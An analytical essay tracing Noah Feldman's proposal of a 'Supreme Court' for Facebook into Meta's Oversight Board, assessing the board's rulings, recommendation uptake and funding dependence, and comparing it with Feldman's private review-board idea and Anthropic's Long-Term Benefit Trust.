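# Noah Feldman's "Supreme Court" for Facebook, the Oversight Board, and the lessons drawn for AI companies

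## Feldman's proposal and the board Facebook built from it

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or keep them up. Meta pays for the board through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. Noah Feldman, a professor of constitutional law at Harvard, proposed the idea to the company in January 2018 as a "Supreme Court" for its hardest questions about speech. (Meta was called Facebook until October 2021, and its early documents on the board use that name.) Feldman has since suggested related institutions for AI companies.

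### Facebook's troubles by 2018

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, label, restrict or leave up. Meta does this under its Community Standards, the published rules on what users may post. Users report some posts, software finds others, and thousands of reviewers apply the rules. When Facebook removed a post in early 2018, the user could do little about it. "There's not really a way to appeal that," Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, admitted in an April interview that Facebook quoted in its June 2019 report on the plans for the board.

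Kate Klonick, a law professor, spent eighteen months watching Facebook create the board. In *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), she describes the scandals that preceded the board. In September 2016 Facebook removed "The Terror of War", the Vietnam photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack, and suspended the Norwegian writer who had posted it. Then came the revelations of foreign interference in that year's US election. In March 2018 Facebook acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had improperly obtained the data of 87 million users. In Myanmar, people used Facebook's services to organise mobs against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. Klonick counts nine hearings in the US Congress on technology platforms between 2017 and 2019.

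Facebook had been too quick to delete the photograph and too slow to delete calls for violence in Myanmar, so simply tightening or loosening enforcement would have made one of the two problems worse. Governments could not easily solve these problems either, because the First Amendment limits what US authorities can do about speech, and Germany's law against online hate speech applies only in Germany.

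### A bike ride and two papers

Feldman had just finished a biography of James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, and had earlier worked on constitutions in Iraq and Tunisia. He was in California to talk about Madison at Stanford, and was also discussing moderation with people at Facebook. Klonick (2021) reports in *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* that he was staying with Sheryl Sandberg, a college friend who was then Facebook's chief operating officer. He told Klonick that he was on a ride in the hills behind Palo Alto when "it suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court." He wrote up the idea and gave it to Sandberg, who showed it to Zuckerberg.

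Feldman has dated the idea to the end of January 2018. Klonick has a copy of the memo dated 30 January, and Harvard Law School also puts the pitch in that month. The host of a talk Feldman gave in 2020, however, placed the ride in 2017.

Others had wanted outside review of moderation before Feldman. In the Santa Clara Principles, drafted around the same time, a group of academics and civil-liberties organisations asked platforms to consider it, and the free-expression group Article 19 proposed a council for the whole industry. Klonick found that people inside Facebook were already working on something similar. Feldman contributed the model of a constitutional court, and he had a friend who could present it to Zuckerberg.

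The January memo, "A Supreme Court for Facebook", urged social media companies in general to create "quasi-legal systems" for difficult questions of free speech. Their judges could cite opinions from the courts of different countries. To readers who might find a corporate tribunal strange, Feldman pointed out that national legal systems had themselves grown out of private courts run by notables or religious authorities. A second paper followed in March, "Facebook Supreme Court: A Governance Solution". Going by the passages that Facebook quotes, he wanted:

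- an independent body on top of the company's existing rule-making, review and internal appeals, which would hear only "truly unusual and difficult cases";
- public explanations of its decisions, and a chance for interested parties to be heard;
- a single, short, public "values commitment" by the company, with freedom of expression at its centre, for the judges to apply.

### The reasoning and the objections to it

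Feldman explained his reasoning in the 2020 talk, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, published a transcript. He started from the claim that unelected founders and executives should not have the last word on questions that affect billions of people, such as whether a US president's post about protesters should come down or what counts as hate speech. Feldman thinks such questions have right answers, but he expects different societies to reach different ones. Leaving the choice to a handful of people in one company made "almost no sense" to him.

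Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who replied to Feldman at the event, agreed with him about the problem but doubted his remedy. A court moves the decision from a few executives to a few eminent outsiders. It is also slow and expensive, and moderation involves billions of items a year, so its cases would be "little pinholes of light" in a very large area. Feldman accepted the description. A court that hears thirty cases a year can still govern millions of posts if each judgment changes the rule for all of them. If a judgment applies only to the post in dispute, Hadfield's objection about scale is close to fatal.

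Feldman favoured a court because, he argued, constitutional courts have managed fights over speech in liberal democracies for half a century or more. He said people accept these courts because the judges are independent and publish their reasons. In a 2019 PBS interview, *Noah Feldman on a "Supreme Court" for Facebook*, he added that almost everyone favours free speech in the abstract, but people lobby hard against the particular posts they hate. A business will tend to give them what they ask for, while an independent body can refuse. The aim was legitimacy in the philosopher's sense, meaning that the decisions would deserve acceptance as well as get it.

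Meta writes its own Community Standards, which weakens the analogy, because a government cannot ordinarily rewrite the constitution after losing a case. Klonick and another legal scholar, Thomas Kadri, warned in 2018 that the company could change its rules to get around rulings it disliked, and suggested something like a constitution that would be harder to amend. Feldman's "values commitment" would partly serve this purpose, though the company would write that too. Published reasons help outsiders argue against a bad decision but give them no means of reversing it.

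Feldman said bluntly that Facebook created the board out of self-interest. Directors and managers owe duties to shareholders, he argued, so it would have been wrong for them to create the board if they had thought it was bad for the company. He challenged his audience to name anyone who had given up power without expecting to gain by it. Even dictators, he said, share power because those who refuse often end up dead. He argued that the public can still trust such an arrangement because the company wants to be trusted and can achieve that only by accepting real independence and openness.

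This is the weakest step, and *Move Slow and Fake Things*, a critique the advocacy group Accountable Tech published in 2020, directly criticizes it. The group called the board "a mere talking point". Zuckerberg had cited it in sworn testimony to Congress in October 2019 and again in a newspaper article the following February, when it had no members. If the promise of a court was already useful in Washington, the company had less reason to build one quickly or make it strong. Klonick heard a policy director joke about how many cases the company would have to let the board win to make it "legit". Part of the criticism no longer applied once the board began to rule, but the objections to how little the board could decide and how much of its structure Meta controlled remained.

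Feldman's last premise was that letting users vote on policy had already failed. In 2009, after an outcry over its terms of service, Facebook announced that it would hold such votes. Only 0.32 per cent of users took part in the first, and the company quietly dropped the scheme in 2012. Feldman thought small organised groups could capture the votes, and that people would make silly choices if they faced no consequences, as when the British public voted to name a ship Boaty McBoatface. Zuckerberg had been looking for ways to give up power for years, and had considered elected user representatives, but kept running into these problems. A court would let him give up power through what Feldman called "devolution, without democratization".

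Hadfield replied that voting is only one way of involving people. She suggested using machine learning to measure how communities react to different kinds of content, and encouraging more competition between platforms with different norms. Feldman was doubtful, observing that philosophers had worked on mass participation for about 2,500 years without solving it. But the failed referendums are thin evidence for going as far as a panel of experts, because they tested only one kind of vote, on a dull subject. During the company's consultation, some people proposed choosing board members by lottery from among users. That would have avoided the turnout problem and much of the capture problem, and the 2009 vote has no bearing on it. Chander (2019), in *A Facebook Supreme Court?*, adapted Churchill's line on democracy, calling such a court the worst idea except for all the others.

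### What Feldman predicted

Feldman expected the board's mandate to grow. In the GovAI talk, he said that constitutional courts have started small and gradually gained power, sometimes retreating when they took too much. Inside the company, he had met some people who feared the board would wreck the business and others who thought it would be purely symbolic. He told both groups that the risk they saw was real, but that the two outcomes could not both happen. Directors would also accept only a narrow start. He believed the board could widen its role immediately by telling Meta to write new rules. He called this "a very, very great power", which overstates it because Meta may decline.

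He also predicted that companies could no longer get away with only pretending to share power, because they now face too much scrutiny. He granted that pretending might be the best strategy if it worked, and he presented his view as an empirical claim about the present that might have been false 25 years earlier. In the 2018 memo, he had guessed that real courts would eventually cite the opinions of Facebook's and Google's tribunals.

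### From announcement to first rulings

Writers give different years for the "launch" of the board because they mean different events.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 April 2018 | Zuckerberg floats something "almost like a Supreme Court" in an interview |
| 15 November 2018 | He announces an independent body with binding decisions |
| 28 January 2019 | The company publishes a draft charter |
| 17 September 2019 | It publishes the final charter |
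| 6 May 2020 | It names the first twenty members |
| October 2020 | Users begin to send appeals |
| 28 January 2021 | The board issues its first rulings |

Douek (2019), in *Facebook's Oversight Board*, called the November announcement part of "one of the most ambitious constitutional projects of the modern era". That same month Feldman presented the idea to Facebook's directors and felt he was not convincing them. Some doubted it would do much for the company's legitimacy, and others worried about rulings that would hurt the business. Zuckerberg spoke up for it and soon ordered the work to begin. The project was meant to limit his power, but it went ahead because the corporate structure lets him decide such things alone.

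The company then consulted more than 650 people from 88 countries at workshops and roundtables, according to *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (Harris, 2019). Participants considered sample cases, including a yearbook photo of a smiling girl with the caption "Kill All Men", which moderators had removed as hate speech. In New York 60 per cent voted to restore it, compared with 40 per cent in Nairobi. The company still chose one board and one set of rules for the world. Feldman defended this by arguing that nobody could say where one culture ends and the next begins, or who speaks for each.

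### What the board can decide

The procedure follows Feldman's design fairly closely. Users can appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases to it. The board picks a few cases that it considers representative and gives each to a panel of five members, whose names it does not publish. The user and Meta submit written arguments, and outside groups may comment, but there is no oral hearing. The other members must ratify the panel's decision, normally within 90 days of Meta's last ruling on the post, and the board publishes its reasons.

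Board members ask first whether Meta followed its own Community Standards and stated values, and then whether the result is consistent with international human rights law, the treaties and principles that states wrote for themselves. The second test seems to owe more to the consultation than to Feldman, who said that international principles would "inform but not dictate" results. The draft charter listed values such as voice, safety, equity and dignity. Ranking Digital Rights (2019), a group that scores technology companies on human rights commitments, objected that privacy was the only explicit human rights principle among them. Campaigners made the same objection at most of the workshops, and sceptics replied that courts and governments interpret the treaties differently across regions. In its first rulings, the board used human rights law to interpret the company's own rules.

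The board differs from a court in the effect of its rulings. Meta must carry out a decision to remove or restore a post unless doing so would break the law. For other posts, the company promises only to look for "identical content with parallel context" and to act if it has the technical and operational capacity. The board can only recommend rule changes, which Meta must consider but may refuse. The board therefore sets no precedent that binds the company, and Hadfield's objection about scale largely applies. Many people at the workshops had wanted the board to do much more, including write all of the company's policies. Zoe Darmé, who ran the consultation, told Klonick that her team tried this in simulations and that participants "never actually wrote a policy".

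The board could also hear only a narrow range of cases. At the start, users could appeal only when Meta had removed a post, though failures to remove posts were behind much of the anger over Myanmar. Meta itself could refer cases about posts it had left up, an arrangement that Evelyn Douek, who had advised the team, said "stacks the deck" in the company's favour. Meta promised to open these appeals to users by mid-2021. The bylaws also excluded private messages, WhatsApp and decisions that the company makes under legal obligations. The board had no authority over the ranking algorithms, which determine how many people see a post. Douek noticed that Meta could therefore avoid a case by pushing an awkward post down the feed instead of removing it.

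Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher at ETH Zurich who also replied to Feldman at the GovAI event, admired the design but feared that such a limited body would distract regulators from the worst harms. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, called it "a gigantic waste of time and money".

### Who appoints and pays the members

Nobody found a way to choose the first members that was free of Meta's influence. Members chosen by Meta would look like its employees, and even if a committee chose them, Meta would still be "picking the pickers", as one participant in the consultation put it. The company chose four co-chairs, who worked with it to select the others. Meta had planned for forty members, but the board began with twenty, among them a former prime minister of Denmark, a former editor of the *Guardian* and a retired US federal judge. Jameel Jaffer, the director of the Knight First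 Amendment Institute, declined to be considered because he feared that Meta would use seats on the board to co-opt its critics. Donald Trump, then president, called Zuckerberg to complain about the selection, but the company did not replace any of the members.

Members serve three-year terms, which Feldman described as automatically renewable. Under the charter, trustees formally appoint members and may remove them early for breaking the code of conduct. Meta cannot directly dismiss a member over a ruling, but it chooses the trustees.

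The trust exists to keep Meta from paying the members directly. Meta initially put in $130 million and committed to fund the trust in advance for at least six years. The trust pays the members, who according to Klonick receive six-figure salaries for about fifteen hours a week, and a separate limited liability company runs the board's operations. Fischer thought this "quite an elegant solution", and it does protect members if Meta is angry about a particular case. It protects the board itself less well, because the board depends on Meta to renew the trust's funding. Feldman had compared the board's independence with that of the US Supreme Court, whose justices hold office for life, but that court does not rely on an endowment renewed by one of its litigants.

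Meta also kept some control over the board's rules. It drafted the bylaws before any members were in place, explaining that it did not want them to spend their first months on procedure. The board cannot amend the most important sections without Meta's consent. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, which Accountable Tech highlighted, Meta, however, needed only to consult the board before changing the deadlines for cases, the procedure for appeals or the types of content open to review, provided that the change did not conflict with the charter or take back a power Meta had already granted.

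## What the board has decided, and how independent it has proved

The board has repeatedly ruled against Meta, which funds it, and says Meta has kept its promise to carry out the rulings. The board's advice on Meta's rules and systems affects far more users than the rulings do, but Meta decides how much of it to follow. Since January 2025, Meta has rewritten major rules without asking the board, and it has reportedly cut the board's funding.

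### Cases and recommendations

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both board members, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Users submit far more appeals than the board can hear. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, according to Social Media Today, or about one decision for every 7,500 appeals.

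The board issued 53 decisions again in 2024. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* lists 32 standard decisions, 19 summary decisions and two expedited ones, plus a policy advisory opinion, in which the board advises on a general question instead of judging a post. The board issues a summary decision when Meta changes its mind about a post after the board has picked the case, so Meta had reversed itself before the board ruled in more than a third of the 2024 decisions. Meta evidently looks at a post again when the board picks the case, which helps the users concerned but not the thousands whose appeals the board passes over.

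The adoption rate for recommendations is harder to determine. The board has published one rate in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and another in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Meta publishes its own, most recently in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Who counted | When | Rate | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight Board | Report on 2024 | 74% of 300-plus | "Implementation or progress" |
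| Oversight Board | December 2025 | 75% of 300-plus | Meta "has implemented" them |
| Yoshino and Lemos | July 2026 | About 75% of 300-plus | Adopted in whole or in part |
| Meta | End of 2025 | 80% of 326 | Meta will implement them, or is exploring whether it can |

Meta's 80 per cent figure mostly measures intentions, since it includes ideas the company has only agreed to consider. The board's 75 per cent is a better guide because its staff ask Meta for proof before counting a change. But "has implemented" is too strong if that figure includes partial adoption, as Yoshino and Lemos say it does.

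Partial adoption can mean very little. Researchers and journalists used a tool called CrowdTangle to follow what spread on Facebook until Meta replaced it with the Content Library. The board asked Meta to give CrowdTangle's former users access to the Content Library within three weeks of their applications. The board said it would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 per cent had got access on time. Meta built a new application portal but refused to share the list, citing privacy. It then marked the recommendation "Implementing in Part" and "Complete" in its progress list for the second half of 2025, and said it would give no further updates.

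The board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75 per cent of researchers could carry on their work with the new tool. Meta described its conversations with users and its log of product changes but reported no survey, and it closed that item in the same way. The board does not have to accept Meta's verdicts in its own count. Still, a rate of 75 per cent could mean that Meta did everything the board asked in most of those cases, or in rather few of them. The rate also counts a clearer notification the same as a rewritten hate speech rule.

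### A deepfake of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The video seems to have been AI-generated, and the sound did not quite match the movements of her face. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and one other person reported it as bullying, but Meta's systems did not send the post for human review. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed it.

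The other person then appealed to the board. When the board raised the case with Meta, the company concluded that the video broke none of its rules and did not need an AI label. On 17 September 2026, about ten months after the post went up, the board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove the video.

A majority of members found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. Meta had argued that it referred only to some refugees. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection. Members also disagreed about misinformation. Most would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label if it had not been hate speech, some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it.

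The board ordered the video removed because of what it implied about refugees, not because of the councillor's own complaint. It held that the bullying rules protect her less because she is a public figure. Under the majority's reasoning, an equally realistic fake in which she said something milder could have stayed on Facebook with a warning label.

The board decided a second case the same day, about an AI-generated video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations across the two. In the councillor's case, the majority wanted Meta to:

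- use "high risk" labels in more situations;
- do more to slow the spread of deceptive AI content;
- punish accounts that keep sharing it more heavily;
- publish data on when it applies its labels.

Meta had to take both videos down and had 60 days, until mid-November, to answer the nine recommendations. The councillor's video and the album containing it had drawn only about 5,000 views, so the recommendations, which Meta could refuse, mattered more to other users than the removals did.

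### Trump, cross-check and Hun Sen

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and then asked the board to review the suspension. The board ruled on 5 May. In a later summary, it said it had agreed that Trump broke the rules by praising the rioters, but found that the rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension. The board gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty, the Columbia Journalism Review noted at the time. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and in January 2023 it announced that Trump could return.

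Meta therefore complied with the ruling but still decided by itself how long to exclude a former president. The board had a respectable reason for leaving that decision to Meta. Facebook had imposed a penalty that was not in its own rules, and board members did not want to invent one for it. But Feldman had proposed a court so that executives would not have the last word on such questions.

The board also made recommendations in its ruling. Meta adopted one in August 2022, when it created a protocol for crises such as wars and contested elections. In another, the board asked for figures on account restrictions, with reasons, for every region and country. Meta closed that recommendation in 2025 by pointing to reports that cover the member states of the European Union.

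Meta's cross-check programme, which a whistleblower revealed to the public, gave prominent accounts extra review before the company removed their posts. During this review, a post that moderators had already identified as breaking the rules could stay up for days, when most people would see it, and backlogs sometimes extended this to weeks or months. The board examined the programme in a non-binding advisory opinion. Meta admitted to the board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

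The board made 32 recommendations. It says Meta changed how it draws up and audits the list of protected accounts, and worked through the backlog. Meta reported that, for 90 per cent of the reviews created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve them was 96 per cent lower than in the previous six months. This self-reported figure leaves out the remaining tenth, where the longest delays might be, but the change is large for advice that Meta could have ignored.

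Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video that Meta decided to leave up. In June 2023 the board overturned that decision and called on Meta to suspend his accounts. Meta had to remove the video, and did. The suspension was only a recommendation, and Meta declined it that August, so Hun Sen could keep posting.

### What the recommendations have changed

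Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the rulings. The figures in the Oversight Board's five-year review mostly support him. The board argued that an Iranian protest slogan, which can mean "death to" or "down with" the supreme leader Ali Khamenei, was political rhetoric and not a threat. After Meta agreed to allow it, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. Daily posts that contained it and had over 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 per cent.

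Meta has also changed how it treats people who break a rule. Since early 2025, most first-time offenders have been able to complete a short lesson about the rule instead of receiving a strike against their account. Nearly three million people started the lesson in a three-month period, and more than 80 per cent of them finished it. Users can now explain the context of a post when they appeal, and Meta tells them when it has removed something at a government's request.

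The increases in speech are before-and-after comparisons, so events in Iran could explain part of the first one. The lessons and notifications are easier to attribute to the board, because Meta introduced them in response to specific recommendations. In both cases the board got a general change by persuading Meta, whereas Feldman's idea was that each judgment would set the rule for millions of other posts. In a 2022 review of the board's record, David Wong and Luciano Floridi counted Meta's control over its precedents among the board's main weaknesses.

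### Douek's verdict

In the fullest academic assessment, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Evelyn Douek (2024) concluded that the board had proved many of its early sceptics wrong. It had achieved "meaningful independence", pushed against its narrow remit, and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. It had also revealed information about systems that nobody outside Meta could otherwise see.

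Douek argues that the board has avoided the work that most needed doing. In high-profile cases, she says, members have too often declined to give a final answer. The Trump ruling is an obvious example, and she cites the *New York Times* headline "Facebook's 'Supreme Court' Tells Zuckerberg He's the Decider". The board also applies human rights law, which restrains governments, without properly explaining how it should apply to a company. Unlike a state, a platform can't jail people for chanting a slogan it has banned, though it may carry more of the conversation than any newspaper. Douek thinks the board was uniquely placed to work out what follows from such differences, but has treated them shallowly.

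She also doubts the board's measures of success, because they track whether Meta makes a change and not whether the change improves anyone's life or rights. The five-year review, published after her article, partly addresses this by counting restored posts, which is closer to what matters than counting adopted recommendations. That count still does not show whether the people posting were better off or whether others were harmed.

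Douek attributes all this to the board's incentives. Her related essay, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, argues that members' desire for influence led them to prefer consensus and simplicity to hard questions of principle. The approach worked in the sense that legal databases now carry the board's decisions alongside official materials, and Israel's Supreme Court has mentioned it in a judgment. But this is legitimacy only in the sociological sense that people accept the board, and Douek argues that a body can gain acceptance without doing much to deserve it.

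A defender could say the board is sensible to be cautious, because its authority lasts only as long as Meta allows. This justifies the board's silence on broad principles better than it justifies the Trump ruling, since Meta had already promised to obey whatever the board decided. The deepfake decision, with its open disagreements about hate speech and misinformation, also looks less like a search for consensus, though it is only one case.

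The board disputes the charge about human rights law. It concedes that applying governments' duties to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination", but maintains that it has done more than anybody in any industry to work out how. It also admits that it negotiates constantly with Meta and never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

### Missing data and the changes of January 2025

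The board depends on Meta to answer questions about cases and to supply evidence that recommendations have taken effect, and Meta has not always done so. After moderators wrongly removed posts from both sides of the US abortion debate, the board asked the company to regularly publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. Meta had not provided the data by the five-year review, so outsiders could not tell whether the errors were isolated or systematic. Meta has also not fully met requests to explain how certain its software must be before removing a post without human review.

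In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, loosen its hate speech rules and stop looking proactively for many kinds of violation. The loosened rules had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users, among others. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policies, but it did not do so this time, and the charter did not require it to.

Critics asked what the board was still for. Paolo Carozza, a board member and now co-chair, replied in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* that the board was already working on the rewritten hate speech policy. In April 2025 the board responded formally. It complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending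 decree*) and had not said whether it had first examined the risks to human rights. Paul and Wang (2025) reported in *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* that the board made 17 recommendations. Carozza told them that Meta was still referring cases at the usual rate.

One of the recommendations concerned Community Notes, which Meta was adopting in place of fact-checkers and which lets users add context to misleading posts. The board wanted Meta to keep comparing the notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", so the recommendation counts towards its 80 per cent.

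Meta did ask the board for an advisory opinion in November 2025, before taking Community Notes abroad. The board warned of human rights risks the following March. By September 2026 Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, possibly to replace professional fact-checking there too. The board could only repeat its advice. It urged Meta to keep both the notes and the fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

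### Money, and work for other companies

In 2022 Meta added another $150 million to the board's trust. In 2024 it promised further annual payments for three years. Paul and Wang put these at $35 million or more, though later reports give $30 million. Meta cannot take back money it has paid in.

In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. According to Platformer's sources, the company had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected layoffs. The sources also said that Meta's referrals, which Carozza had described as steady a year earlier, had slowed in recent months.

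In the autumn of 2025 the board opened talks with Meta about working for other companies, including AI developers. Meta would have to approve changes to the board's legal documents. Later in April, Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had so far declined to move forward. Meta had readily agreed to amend the documents before, when the trust paid for a new body to settle moderation disputes in Europe. Engadget's source pointed out that board members have spent years hearing confidential details of Meta's systems, and that Meta now competes with some of the companies they might advise.

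That is a reasonable commercial worry, and confidentiality rules might address part of it. But the board is still in an awkward position, because Meta can both reduce its funding and stop it from earning money elsewhere. The source added that Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028. Meta's spokesperson said the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". The board said it was in "meaningful discussions" about its future and that its daily work and mandate had not changed.

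On 28 May 2026 the board announced new funding from Meta. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, wrote that the money would secure the board's operations through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them and respond to recommendations. The sum was $13 million, Social Media Today reported, which is less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year. The funding does not necessarily change any plan to stop paying after 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, noted that it was still undecided whether the board would work for AI companies.

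The pressure has not noticeably softened the board's public criticism of Meta. In September, four months after the new money arrived, it called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". On 20 October its co-chairs issued a statement on election integrity (Oversight Board, 2026) in light of Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings", the name of a US protest movement. So far the trust seems to have protected members from punishment for particular rulings, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the need for new funding affects which cases the board chooses to hear.

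## Feldman's ideas for AI companies and Anthropic's trust

In his 2020 talk for GovAI, Feldman said that institutions other than a "Supreme Court" might suit some AI decisions better. His main suggestion was a private version of the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that can approve or forbid research at a university or hospital. He later worked on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Unlike a court or an IRB, the LTBT has trustees who choose most of the company's directors.

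### A review board that companies could hire

Scientists need permission from an institutional review board (IRB) before experimenting on people, and the university or hospital cannot overrule a refusal. Feldman said that an IRB belongs to the institution but its members typically come from outside. He found it remarkable that companies had not really tried the model. A company could set up an IRB through an independent foundation, much as Meta did with the Oversight Board, but that is expensive. A non-profit foundation could instead run one for companies to use. Feldman was also "toying with" creating a private body that companies could in effect rent.

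He sketched a procedure that would run roughly as follows:

1. The company publicly commits to submit certain difficult decisions about deploying its AI over the next two or five years, each at a set point.
2. The IRB, which includes AI experts and ethicists, inspects the system and agrees to keep its details secret.
3. The IRB approves the plan or blocks it, and the company must obey.
4. The IRB tells the public what it checked and how.

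Feldman's example was a financial company with a secret algorithm for judging who is creditworthy. If society already discriminates against some groups, the algorithm may learn to do the same. Even if the company instructs it to ignore those patterns, it may use other data as a proxy, with the same effect. The IRB would inspect the algorithm and say publicly whether the company was using the best available methods to limit discrimination.

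Inspecting a machine-learning system may not reveal much, because people cannot always interpret what it has learned. Feldman therefore drew on the work of Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, who argues that the only really reliable check is to run the algorithm and measure the outcomes. Opponents of discrimination in housing and employment have long used such tests. The IRB would make sure the company repeated the tests as new data came in, and the public could probably see both the method and the results.

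Feldman again relied on the company's self-interest, because a company gains little from the approval of a body that cannot refuse. But companies could still look for the most lenient IRB, and an IRB that depends on their fees has a reason not to refuse too often. A commitment of several years helps with the search for leniency, because the company could not switch IRBs after one bad result. It helps less with the dependence on fees, because the commitment eventually runs out, as Meta's funding of the Oversight Board does.

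Gillian Hadfield, who had criticised the court model at the same event, thought the confidential inspections were a great idea. Feldman conceded to her that an IRB, like a court, leaves decisions to a small elite.

His alternative was a regulator for the whole industry, which the companies would create but not control. He thought it could work more efficiently than a government agency and keep commercial secrets better. It would also face less political pressure and have less reason to forbid things just to avoid blame. He knew that people would compare it to the Motion Picture Association, which the film studios largely control, and he proposed independent funding and openness in response. A single regulator would stop companies from choosing whichever regulator suited them best, provided that they all joined.

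Feldman also cited Google's outside council on AI as an example of "exactly what not to do". Google announced the council in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. He concluded that a company should not rely on advisers it appoints itself if it will react badly when people criticise the choice. Meta did better on this point when it kept the Oversight Board's members despite Trump's complaints.

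### How Anthropic's trust works

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, write that they worked closely with Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. Anthropic also thanks the two men for helping to design the trust and "red team" it (look for ways it could fail). Neither account credits Feldman with the original idea or any particular feature. Anthropic had already written an early version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021.

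In an ordinary company only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which gives directors a strong reason to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him, and that a public benefit charter tries to avoid that situation. But the public still has no way to remove directors who get the balance wrong. Anthropic expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people who never deal with the company, so it created a stockholder with no financial interest in Anthropic.

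That stockholder is the trust. Its special "Class T" stock lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original plan, it would fill one of five seats, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four.

The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model among these steps.

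Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. They could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

In October 2026, four of the trust's five places were filled, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Weeks before joining the trust, Stubbs stepped down as an AI adviser at Harvard, where he helped secure access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's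 *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

In early October, loops listed three directors the trust had chosen: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, by a process of elimination, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and a representative of investors. The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei could normally break a tie. The trustees had the right to a majority but had not used it for months.

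The three institutions have quite different powers:

| | Oversight Board | Feldman's private IRB | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it decides | Whether a post stays up | Whether a project may go ahead | Who fills a majority of board seats |
| When it acts | After Meta's decision | Before deployment | When it elects or removes directors |
| Power over a single decision | Binding | Binding | Only indirect, through the directors |
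| What the public learns | Reasons for each ruling | What the IRB tested, and probably the results | Who the directors are, and some general commentary |

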